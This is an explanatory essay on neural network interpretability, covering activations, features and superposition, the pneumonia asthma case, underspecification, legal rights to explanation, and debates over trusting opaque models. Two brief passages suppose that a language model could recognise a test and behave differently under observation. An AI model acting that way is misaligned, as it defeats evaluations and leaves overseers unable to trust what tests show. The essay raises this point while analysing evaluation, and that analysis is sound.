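# Why a Prediction Needs a Reason, and How Interpretability Tries to Explain What Neural Networks Represent

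## What is a neural network's representation, and what does interpretability try to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm changes a little at a time until the function's outputs fit a large set of examples. Such networks now recognise faces, write text and help design drugs, often better than earlier methods did. Their outputs come with no explanation of how they were produced, and interpretability is the field of research that tries to supply one. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, define interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human can understand, which for a picture might be colours, materials and parts of objects. Any such explanation has to connect those terms to the numbers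 that make up the network.

### From an input to a prediction

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels enters a network as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, containing 10,000 brightness values. The vector goes through a series of layers, each made of many small units. A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. One common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. A neuron with the weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 produces 5. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is −1 and the neuron produces 0. Without the non-linear function, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum.

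A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The list of numbers a layer produces is also called its activation. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed after training. A network's representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes information about that input.

At the end comes the readout, which is again a weighted sum. Suppose that the last hidden layer has three units, that a certain picture produces the activations (2, 1, 3), and that the network has to choose between "cat" and "car". Each class has three weights of its own, here (1, −1, 2) for "cat" and (2, 3, −1) for "car":

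cat: 1×2 + (−1)×1 + 2×3 = 7

car: 2×2 + 3×1 + (−1)×3 = 4

"Cat" leads by 3 points. The softmax, a standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives it a probability of about 95%. With so few numbers, it is easy to see where the lead came from.

| Activation | Adds to "cat" | Adds to "car" | Net push towards "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| 3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |

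The third unit outweighed the other two, which both counted against "cat". That is a correct and complete description of the readout, but almost anyone asking why the network answered "cat" would also want to know what the third unit represents. It may track whiskers, or it may track the kind of carpet on which people like to photograph their cats. Either would explain the output, but only whiskers would be a good reason to believe it.

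The network computes the total in the last column of the table by multiplying the three activations by −1, −4 and 3 and adding the results. A fixed combination like this is a direction. If the three activations are the coordinates of a point in space, the total measures how far the point lies along that direction. The network answers "cat" whenever the total is positive. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on all the others.

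### The same steps in a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that handles text in small units called tokens. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a token may be a whole word or a piece of one, and the model's task in training is to predict the next token from those before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture in a way that most later work has adopted. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the embedding. Every layer then takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

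final vector = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

Attention layers, which move information from one token's vector to another's, alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each token's vector separately. The MLPs contain the neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applies a non-linear function to it, and the layer adds a weighted combination of the resulting activations back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, and the stream has from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

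In the last step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. The scores become probabilities in the same way as for the cat and the car. Since the final vector is a sum, each token's score can be divided into one share per layer, apart from a rescaling step. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model with all its layers removed can use only the present token, so the best it can learn is how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" tends to come after "Barack". Anything a real model does beyond this depends on what its layers add.

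The residual stream is awkward to read because nothing in the architecture ties a particular meaning to, say, its 17th number. One could rotate the whole space in which the stream's vectors lie, adjust all the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly the same but has entirely different numbers in the stream. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the activations of MLP neurons, however, would change the result, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives some reason to hope that a single neuron means something, but it is far from a guarantee.

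### Dense codes, sparse codes and features

A network could use three numbers to represent whether a picture contains fur, wheels or water. It could use one number for each property, or spread each property over all three numbers.

| The picture shows | One number per property | Every property spread out |
|---|---|---|
| fur | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| wheels | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 2) |
| water | (0, 0, 1) | (1, −2, 2) |
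| fur and wheels | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 3) |

If we extend the middle column to a thousand properties, it becomes a sparse representation, in which only a handful of numbers are non-zero for any one picture. The right-hand column is a dense representation, in which most numbers are non-zero for every picture and no number has a meaning on its own. Both columns contain the same information. We can recover the fur from the dense code by multiplying its three numbers by 2, 2 and 1, adding the results, and dividing by 9. This gives 1 for a dog in a car, (0, 3, 3), and 0 for wheels alone. Fur therefore has its own direction, and a later layer can pick it out with one weighted sum. A person cannot pick it out by inspecting the numbers one by one. For the dog in the car, the first number is 0 even though two properties that affect it are present, because their effects cancel out.

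The dense code is hard to read because training produces the directions without recording a list of them. Real networks may also represent more properties than there are numbers in their activations, using directions that overlap (the superposition hypothesis). Much recent work relies on sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that researchers train to rewrite dense activations as sparse ones.

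Researchers call a property that a network encodes in this way a feature, but the word is ambiguous. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a feature as a single number that depends on the input, and in practice treat it as a direction, often just one neuron. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of larger circuits among the things now called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle that carries information and the content it carries. In the example above, the vehicle is the direction (2, 2, 1) and the content is fur. Which contents a network has learned and which vehicles carry them are separate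 questions, and researchers can easily make progress on one without the other.

The most careful early evidence that a neuron encodes a given property comes from the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they generated images from scratch to excite these neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. The photographs that excited a neuron most contained curves at one particular angle. As the researchers rotated such a photograph, the neuron responded less and less, and a neighbour tuned to the next angle became active. The incoming weights linked each neuron to simpler curve detectors in the layer before, arranged along the shape of a curve. Finally, the researchers used this understanding to set all the weights by hand, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They conceded that something else might excite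 the neurons on rare occasions. The evidence for this family is about as good as one could ask for, but it does not extend to every neuron in the same network, since one of them responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

### Why the weights explain nothing by themselves

Anyone who has a network's file can look up the exact value of every weight. In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, the vision researcher Thomas Fel prefers "glass box" to the usual "black box" because people can see all the numbers but do not yet know what they mean.

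Neural networks are hard to explain partly because they are so large. ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, has about 50 million weights and performs some 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). A printout of all of them would be a complete explanation of the output, but no human could use it. Gilpin and colleagues conclude that one has to judge an explanation both by its completeness and by whether a person can understand it, and that there is a tradeoff between the two.

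Size is not the only reason networks are hard to understand. Zhang and colleagues rightly count the Linux source code as interpretable despite its overwhelming size, because people wrote it and divided it into named parts with purposes. A network's weights are instead set by a training algorithm, which measures the error on some examples, adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which an engineer without the source code must reverse engineer. If anything, this comparison is too optimistic, since a compiled program at least began as source code that someone wrote with intentions in mind.

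Training can produce a network that solves a problem in a way quite foreign to the people who trained it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person adds and carries, but the transformer used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

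### Two questions for an interpreter

Gilpin and colleagues distinguish between explaining a network's processing and explaining its representation. Explaining processing means showing why a particular input leads to a particular output. They compare this explanation to a program's execution trace, the record of what it did on one run. Explaining representation means describing what information the network contains, which they compare to a program's data structures. In the cat example, the table of contributions dealt with processing, while the choice between whiskers and carpet concerns representation. Explaining a single prediction through the network's internals requires both, because a trace through units that nobody can identify explains no more than the table did.

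Gilpin and colleagues distinguish between studies of representation in whole layers, in single units and in directions. For whole layers, they report that researchers took the output of an internal layer in a network trained to classify everyday objects and fed it to a simple classifier, which told bird species apart better than the best specialised systems of the day. The layer evidently held a lot of information about birds, but the original network may not have used that information for its own predictions. To explain a prediction, an interpreter must show that the network contains the relevant information and uses it. Williams and colleagues include use in their definition of a representation, which has the function of carrying information about something outside the system and thereby driving suitable behaviour.

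### How the field came to study internal features

Barez and colleagues trace the idea that networks spread concepts over many units to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. That work also showed that a network could learn such codes by itself. Modern interpretability work began when deep networks started to succeed at recognising images. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in later ones. Within two years others had manually inspected networks that process text and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

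Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish his group's work on features and the connections between them from work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Most interpretability research on images used saliency maps at the time, but doubts about their reliability were growing. Olah's group moved from images to language in 2021. Language researchers had been analysing the insides of their models since at least 2016, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers often reinvented existing methods and rediscovered known findings. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of weights.

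Researchers' aims have since diverged. Some want a complete causal account of what a model computes, while others settle for partial knowledge that helps them monitor or correct it. Many also assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues describe this assumption as largely untested.

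## What is missing from a prediction that comes without a reason?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but it rejected them because nobody could tell what they had learned (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

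The researchers measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one set of patients the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up one weighted term per patient characteristic, scored 0.77. On another set the networks led by only about 0.02, and the project chose logistic regression despite their higher scores on both.

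Another method in the comparison, which produced readable if-then rules, revealed the problem. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. A model that used the same pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without the care that kept their death rate low.

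More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. Removing the rule would, if anything, have lowered the test score.

The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule too, because they were more accurate models trained on the same records. This is plausible, but nobody found the rule inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to correct for asthma, such as deleting it from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the networks might contain other patterns of this kind. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network could associate pregnancy with lower risk and recommend sending pregnant women home. In the logistic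 regression, anyone could see the asthma weight and change it from negative to positive.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found some evidence that the worry was sound. They trained an additive model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. Such a model takes a score for each characteristic from a curve that a doctor can inspect, then adds these scores to those for a few pairs of characteristics. The total is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The asthma pattern turned up again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also been treated earlier and more aggressively, but had not confirmed it.

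In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) imagined a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on data from a million patients, and declared it unsafe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case shows only the narrower point that a pattern can be true of the records and still be dangerous to use, and that a good test score does not reveal the danger.

### Equal scores, different reasons

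Suppose two networks learn to recognise tumours in scans from one hospital. One relies on how the lesion looks, and the other on a small mark that one of the hospital's scanners leaves in the corner of the picture. Staff have sent most patients with suspected tumours to that scanner, so the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. On a test set of 1,000 scans, half of them with tumours, each network gets 950 right. A second hospital buys both networks. Lesions look the same there, but the mark matches the diagnosis only half the time.

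| The network relies on | Correct at the first hospital | Correct at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| the lesion | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| the scanner mark | 950 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |

The second network is now no better than a coin toss, and nobody could have predicted this from the test scores. Its stated confidence would not reveal the problem either, because it learned that the mark is right 95% of the time and would still report 95% at the new hospital. Comparing the two networks' answers would help a little. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 test scans, which shows that they work differently but not which one to buy. An engineer could cover the mark and test again, but only if they already suspected it. An explanation that identified the mark would reveal the problem even to people who had never suspected it.

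*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar case with real pictures. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink may have carried information that the lesion's appearance did not, for instance from other examinations. If so, a network could reach the best possible test score only by using the ink, and training on those pictures would have pushed any network towards the same mistake.

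The lesion and the scanner mark pose a different problem, because they predict equally well at the first hospital and nothing in the training favours either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, which the engineers set aside from the same source for testing. Arbitrary details determine which of these models the engineers get.

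The simplest case in the paper is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person remains infectious. At the start, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

and early case counts reveal nothing beyond this difference. Suppose that β is 0.5 and D is 5, or that β is 0.4 and D is 10. The growth rate is 0.3 per day either way, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. Yet in the first version about 23% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 40%. With other values, D'Amour and colleagues obtained peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

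Nobody can write down the alternatives for a deep network in this way. D'Amour and colleagues instead trained the same network many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. They trained 50 copies of a ResNet image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the ordinary test set, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures did little or nothing to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary test set, two copies gave different answers for about 16% of the pictures on average.

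They found the same effect in systems built for practical use. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more in accuracy on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for all four camera types in the training data, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type. They also trained a hundred versions of a system based on BERT, an early transformer, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between how strongly a version associated each occupation with women and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

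D'Amour and colleagues compared only outputs, so their experiments do not show what any single copy relied on. They mainly recommend testing models explicitly for the behaviour an application requires, rather than explaining how the models work. Their BERT model also had only 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. We cannot infer from these 2020 results how often today's models rely on shortcuts, which are rules that work for the available data without solving the intended problem.

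However, scale did not reliably remove the variation in 2020. A larger image classifier with far more training data varied less than ResNet under pixelation but more under altered contrast. If two models of any size behave alike on everything that resembles the training data and differently elsewhere, a test on similar data cannot distinguish them. A specially designed test might, unless a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour.

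### What the training objective leaves out

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observes that the usual measures of accuracy require only a model's predictions and the right answers, so they can be computed even for a model that nobody understands. People who have seen the accuracy score and still want an explanation must therefore want something that the score does not measure. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring system to select productive people but also to act ethically and legally, and ethics and legality are hard to turn into a number that a training algorithm can maximise. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretability arises when performance on a test set does not reflect the real consequences of using a model.

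The argument works best when one can say what the mismatch is. Lipton rightly doubts the popular claim that people need explanations to trust a model. If trust only means confidence that the model performs well, sufficient accuracy justifies it and an explanation adds nothing. But people may also care about which cases a model gets wrong. They lose nothing by handing decisions to a model that fails only where human experts also fail, but they have a reason to keep supervising one that fails on cases the experts would have got right, even if it is more accurate on average.

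The world can also change in response to a model. Lipton's example is the credit score, which a borrower can improve by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This does not make repayment any more likely, so once enough people do it, the score predicts repayment less accurately.

Engineers often cannot simply write a better objective, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) explain in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that explanations are needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, and they distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and plan for it. But when part of the problem is missing from its formal statement, the resulting errors do not appear in any calculation.

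Nobody can list all the situations in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a fair model but be unable to define fairness completely, and so may overlook some biases. A medical system that optimises cholesterol levels may not account for whether patients will take the pills. Sometimes designers have stated two aims exactly, such as privacy and accuracy, but do not know how much of one they will have to give up for the other. Scientists who want to understand something cannot specify in advance what they hope to find out.

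Doshi-Velez and Kim think a prediction needs no explanation when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested it in real use. Their example is sorting letters by postcode. People who consider tested accuracy sufficient would exempt many more cases.

In the pneumonia project, for example, the models learned to predict who would die after receiving the usual treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it. With records of untreated patients, the researchers could have trained and tested their models on the right question and would have had less need for readable rules. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to alter or randomise patients' care just to collect better data, so the researchers had no way to measure what they knew was missing.

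An explanation does not necessarily supply what accuracy leaves out. The asthma rule alarmed the researchers only because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia. If the rule had concerned an obscure blood value, the researchers might have accepted it as a discovery. An explanation helps fill a gap in the objective when its reader knows something that the training data did not contain.

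### What people can do with a reason

Like the carpet in the cat example, the scanner mark explains the second network's answers but is not a good reason to believe them. An explanation can be most valuable in such cases, because anyone who knows about the mark can predict, before any patient is harmed, that the network will fail wherever the mark has a different meaning.

The same knowledge shows what needs correcting, but some models are easier to correct than others. Caruana and colleagues built their additive model so that the score from each curve averages zero over the training patients. An expert can therefore delete the asthma curve without changing the rest of the model. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may be spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. Deleting asthma from the inputs may not be enough, because other entries in the record, such as wheezing,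 could partly take its place.

Even a correct prediction is often easier to use when it comes with a reason. In the second case study by Caruana and colleagues, a model predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and it gave two patients almost the same high probability, about 93%. For one, the main reason was a long series of recent admissions, and the drugs on record suggested a persistent infection and heart disease. The other had received large doses of several chemotherapy and immunosuppressant drugs, which suggested a cancer that was responding badly to treatment. The two patients probably needed quite different help, but a doctor who saw only the probabilities could not have told them apart.

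Lipton makes the same point with a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. Likewise, if a doctor notices that a patient is short of breath, she cannot tell whether to raise the predicted risk unless she knows whether the prediction already reflects the patient's breathing.

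People can also use reasons to learn about the world, or at least about their data. In the additive model, the curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led Caruana and colleagues to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Someone had evidently recorded all of these as zero, meaning normal. In the curve for age, risk rose slightly at 67, perhaps because people who retire change their habits or their health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treat very old patients differently. The second rise may also have been an accident of the data.

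Caruana and colleagues warn against treating such curves as causal. The model learned correlations, and some curves would change shape if one retrained it with other characteristics added or removed. A readable model gives a scientist hypotheses to test.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West titled their June 2026 paper in *Science* "A Narrowing Window to Understand AI". If they are right, researchers cannot count on being able to work out the reasons for a prediction later. Reasons would still matter if the window stayed open, since the asthma rule would have been dangerous in any decade.

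### Contesting a decision

People may also want a reason so that they can challenge a prediction about them. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was actually good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". It was unclear what that information had to include, so the question went to the EU's highest court.

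The judgment came on 27 February 2025. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. An algorithm alone is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The same would presumably be true of a file of network weights.

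A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The ruling comes close to what Lipton argued in 2016, when the right to an explanation was still new. He wrote that for people to contest a decision, the explanation has to make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they are. A customer who learns that an unpaid bill counted against her can dispute it by producing the receipt, which she couldn't do if she learned only that her score was too low. The explanation must also describe what the system really did. Lipton doubted that anyone knew how to prove an explanation correct rather than just soothing, and this doubt matters in practice because the court insists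 on the principles "actually applied".

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, of the part the system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, and Leaseurope, the European association of leasing companies, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. As worded, the right also covers decisions in which an employee has the final say, as long as the decision is based on the system's output.

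It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postpones the obligations for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But the general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and only certain obligations and categories of system have been postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

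*EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), from another law firm, William Fry, reproduces the European Commission's proposal, which postponed three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading the right already applies. However, one of the postponed sections sets the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A lender could therefore argue that nobody can invoke the right before December 2027.

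Neither the ruling nor Article 86 expressly requires anyone to look inside a network. A lender can enter a higher income, leave everything else unchanged, and tell the applicant what income would have turned the refusal into an acceptance. That may be the most useful answer for an applicant who wants to know what to change. But a regulator who suspects that the model penalises people for something nobody has thought to vary would learn much less from it.

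## When is tested accuracy enough without an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than fifty years, and its mechanism was still uncertain in 2019. That year, the philosopher Alex John London cited both drugs to defend opaque machine learning in medicine. He argued that if careful tests show a system diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, doctors should use it even if nobody can explain its answers.

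### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

London accepts that we rightly expect reasons from some experts. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, because engineers know most of the relevant causes. Doctors know far less about the causes of disease, and plausible theories have often led them to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because in theory this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

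London also doubts that human judgement is any more transparent. Doctors constantly adapt treatments to patients who are older or sicker than those in the trials. Nobody can see what information went into such a judgement, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree. Researchers can at least test a program on thousands of cases and improve it step by step.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about science in general. Conclusions from limited observations can always turn out wrong, even when only humans draw them, so it may be too much to demand full transparency from an AI system before believing its outputs. This objection is fair, but discovering that a network relies on a scanner mark doesn't require full transparency.

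Insisting on explanations can also lead to deaths. Suppose 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer, and an opaque system finds 920 of them while a readable one finds 880. Choosing the readable system means missing 40 more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for such losses.

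In the pneumonia case, London accepts the prediction but objects to using it to decide whom to admit. He would therefore approve a system only for the specific decision researchers have tested it on. This is sound advice, but someone first has to notice that the prediction doesn't suit the decision, and the researchers in that project needed a readable rule to notice it.

### What a trial covers

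Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the reasoning behind views like London's as an argument from consistency, which holds that the evidence we accept for other medical treatments should also be enough for machine learning. But the usual evidence for a model is weaker than the evidence for a drug. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so a difference between the groups shows what the drug does to patients. A test set shows only how often a model's predictions match the recorded answers. London is aware of this and wants trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. His argument therefore favours opaque systems that have passed such trials, not ones that have only scored well on held-out data.

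Even a good trial covers only the conditions it sampled. Most results for aspirin carry over from one country to another because every tablet contains the same substance and human bodies are similar enough. A model, however, depends on the scanners, forms and habits of the hospital that supplies its inputs. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. The local doctors may have been wrong, but a hospital in Copenhagen still could not rely on American evidence of reliability and had to collect its own.

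London recommends testing on several data sets, looking for conditions where accuracy drops, and auditing systems after they are introduced. Testing the network at the second hospital would have exposed the scanner mark. These measures work less well for conditions that nobody thinks to include.

Another difference from drugs is that a language model might act differently because it is being tested, if it can distinguish a test from ordinary use. The test would then measure only how the model behaves under observation. This hardly matters for a network that classifies X-rays, but it considerably weakens the analogy for a system that acts on written instructions.

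### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask when doctors are justified in believing an opaque system's outputs. Their answer, computational reliabilism, builds on an older theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the program is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that the next dose is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

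We then need evidence that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma mention several kinds, none of which requires looking inside the program. Developers can compare a program's results with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether the results are merely an artefact of a simplification in the model. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked in the past, and ask experts.

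Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations. To explain an opaque program A, researchers often build a second program P that describes what A does, but P may be opaque too and need a third program to explain it. An appealing description of A's workings therefore still needs evidence, which researchers can try to get by testing P. If, according to P, a diagnosis depends on the colour of a mole, they can change the colour and see whether A's diagnosis changes. By the standards of reliabilism, a program P that passes enough such tests deserves as much belief as dose-AI. Durán and Jongsma themselves count transparency among the signs of reliability, and at one point they even call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism does not require it.

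In later work, Durán makes clear that reliability means more than accuracy. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to classify people in ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals. They used about 1,850 photographs, some 1,120 of them showing people without convictions. The network's AUC was 0.954, which Durán mistakenly treats as the share of correct answers. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as a sign that the network had not merely memorised the photographs.

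Durán argues that such a result could not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was not connected to any theory of these. In addition to technical performance, he therefore looks for evidence that the program implements sound scientific concepts and that it survives debate and replication among experts.

With these additions, reliabilists no longer have to endorse the face classifier, but their position moves closer to the one they oppose. When a network has learned its own features from photographs, it is hard to check whether it uses sound concepts without asking what its predictions rest on. Durán thinks transparency would have helped little here, because the functions that produce an output cannot also justify it. That is true, but examining those functions can still discredit the output. If the network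 had relied on whether people were smiling, for example, showing this would have settled the matter faster than debating the concept of crime.

A justified belief also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that detects whether a premature baby is at increased risk of a life-threatening infection. Even if they all believe the prediction, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of the reliabilist arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including this gap between belief and action. An explanation could sometimes help doctors decide. For example, they might be able to wait if the risk rests on the baby's low birth weight, but perhaps not if it rests on a sudden change in heart rate.

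### Can one get the same benefits in other ways?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, and that they can often reach that goal without it. Some checks require no understanding of a model's weights. An employer can test whether a hiring system disadvantages women by comparing its results for equally qualified men and women, and a hospital can ask pharmacists to recalculate a sample of dose-AI's recommendations.

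Krishnan's point is a useful correction to the habit of treating interpretability as valuable in itself. But such checks work only for aims that someone has already named and can measure. Interpretability can reveal what no one has thought to check for in the incompletely specified problems that concern Doshi-Velez and Kim.

### Nobody can say how they recognise a 2

People recognise a handwritten 2 at a glance but cannot say exactly how, as Geoffrey Hinton pointed out in a 2018 video. In a reply, Keith, a blogger on the statistician Andrew Gelman's site, argues that our failure to understand people is no reason to give up on understanding models. He reasons that a model is an abstraction that people have created, and that we can understand abstractions even when we cannot understand the reality they represent. His co-blogger Jessica discusses the reply in *Not being able to say why you see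 a 2 doesn’t excuse your uninterpretable model* (2021).

Jessica is only partly persuaded. She notes that a single neuron is a simple abstraction, but that it is unclear whether thinking about single neurons helps anyone understand how a whole network behaves. She also thinks that people can say something useful about the 2. They might guess that a visual memory for the forms of words is responsible, and anyone who wants to fix an error first has to know where to look.

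Her readers argued both sides. One compared the problem to sports training. Athletes often describe their own swing wrongly, as video quickly shows, but those who want to improve still try to find out what they are doing. Another thought that good enough tests reduce the need to understand a model, and that engineers have to run such tests anyway. A third said that, according to psychological research, people give inaccurate reports when asked about information they never paid attention to. They have nothing to remember, so they infer how they must have decided.

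A person's stated reasons may be no more faithful than a network's. But researchers can run a network a thousand times on slightly altered inputs or switch off some of its units, which they can't do with a person. The digit example also favors those who want no explanations, because anyone can check the answer by looking, but nobody can look at a patient and check a prediction that they will die within a month.

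### Do explanations improve decisions?

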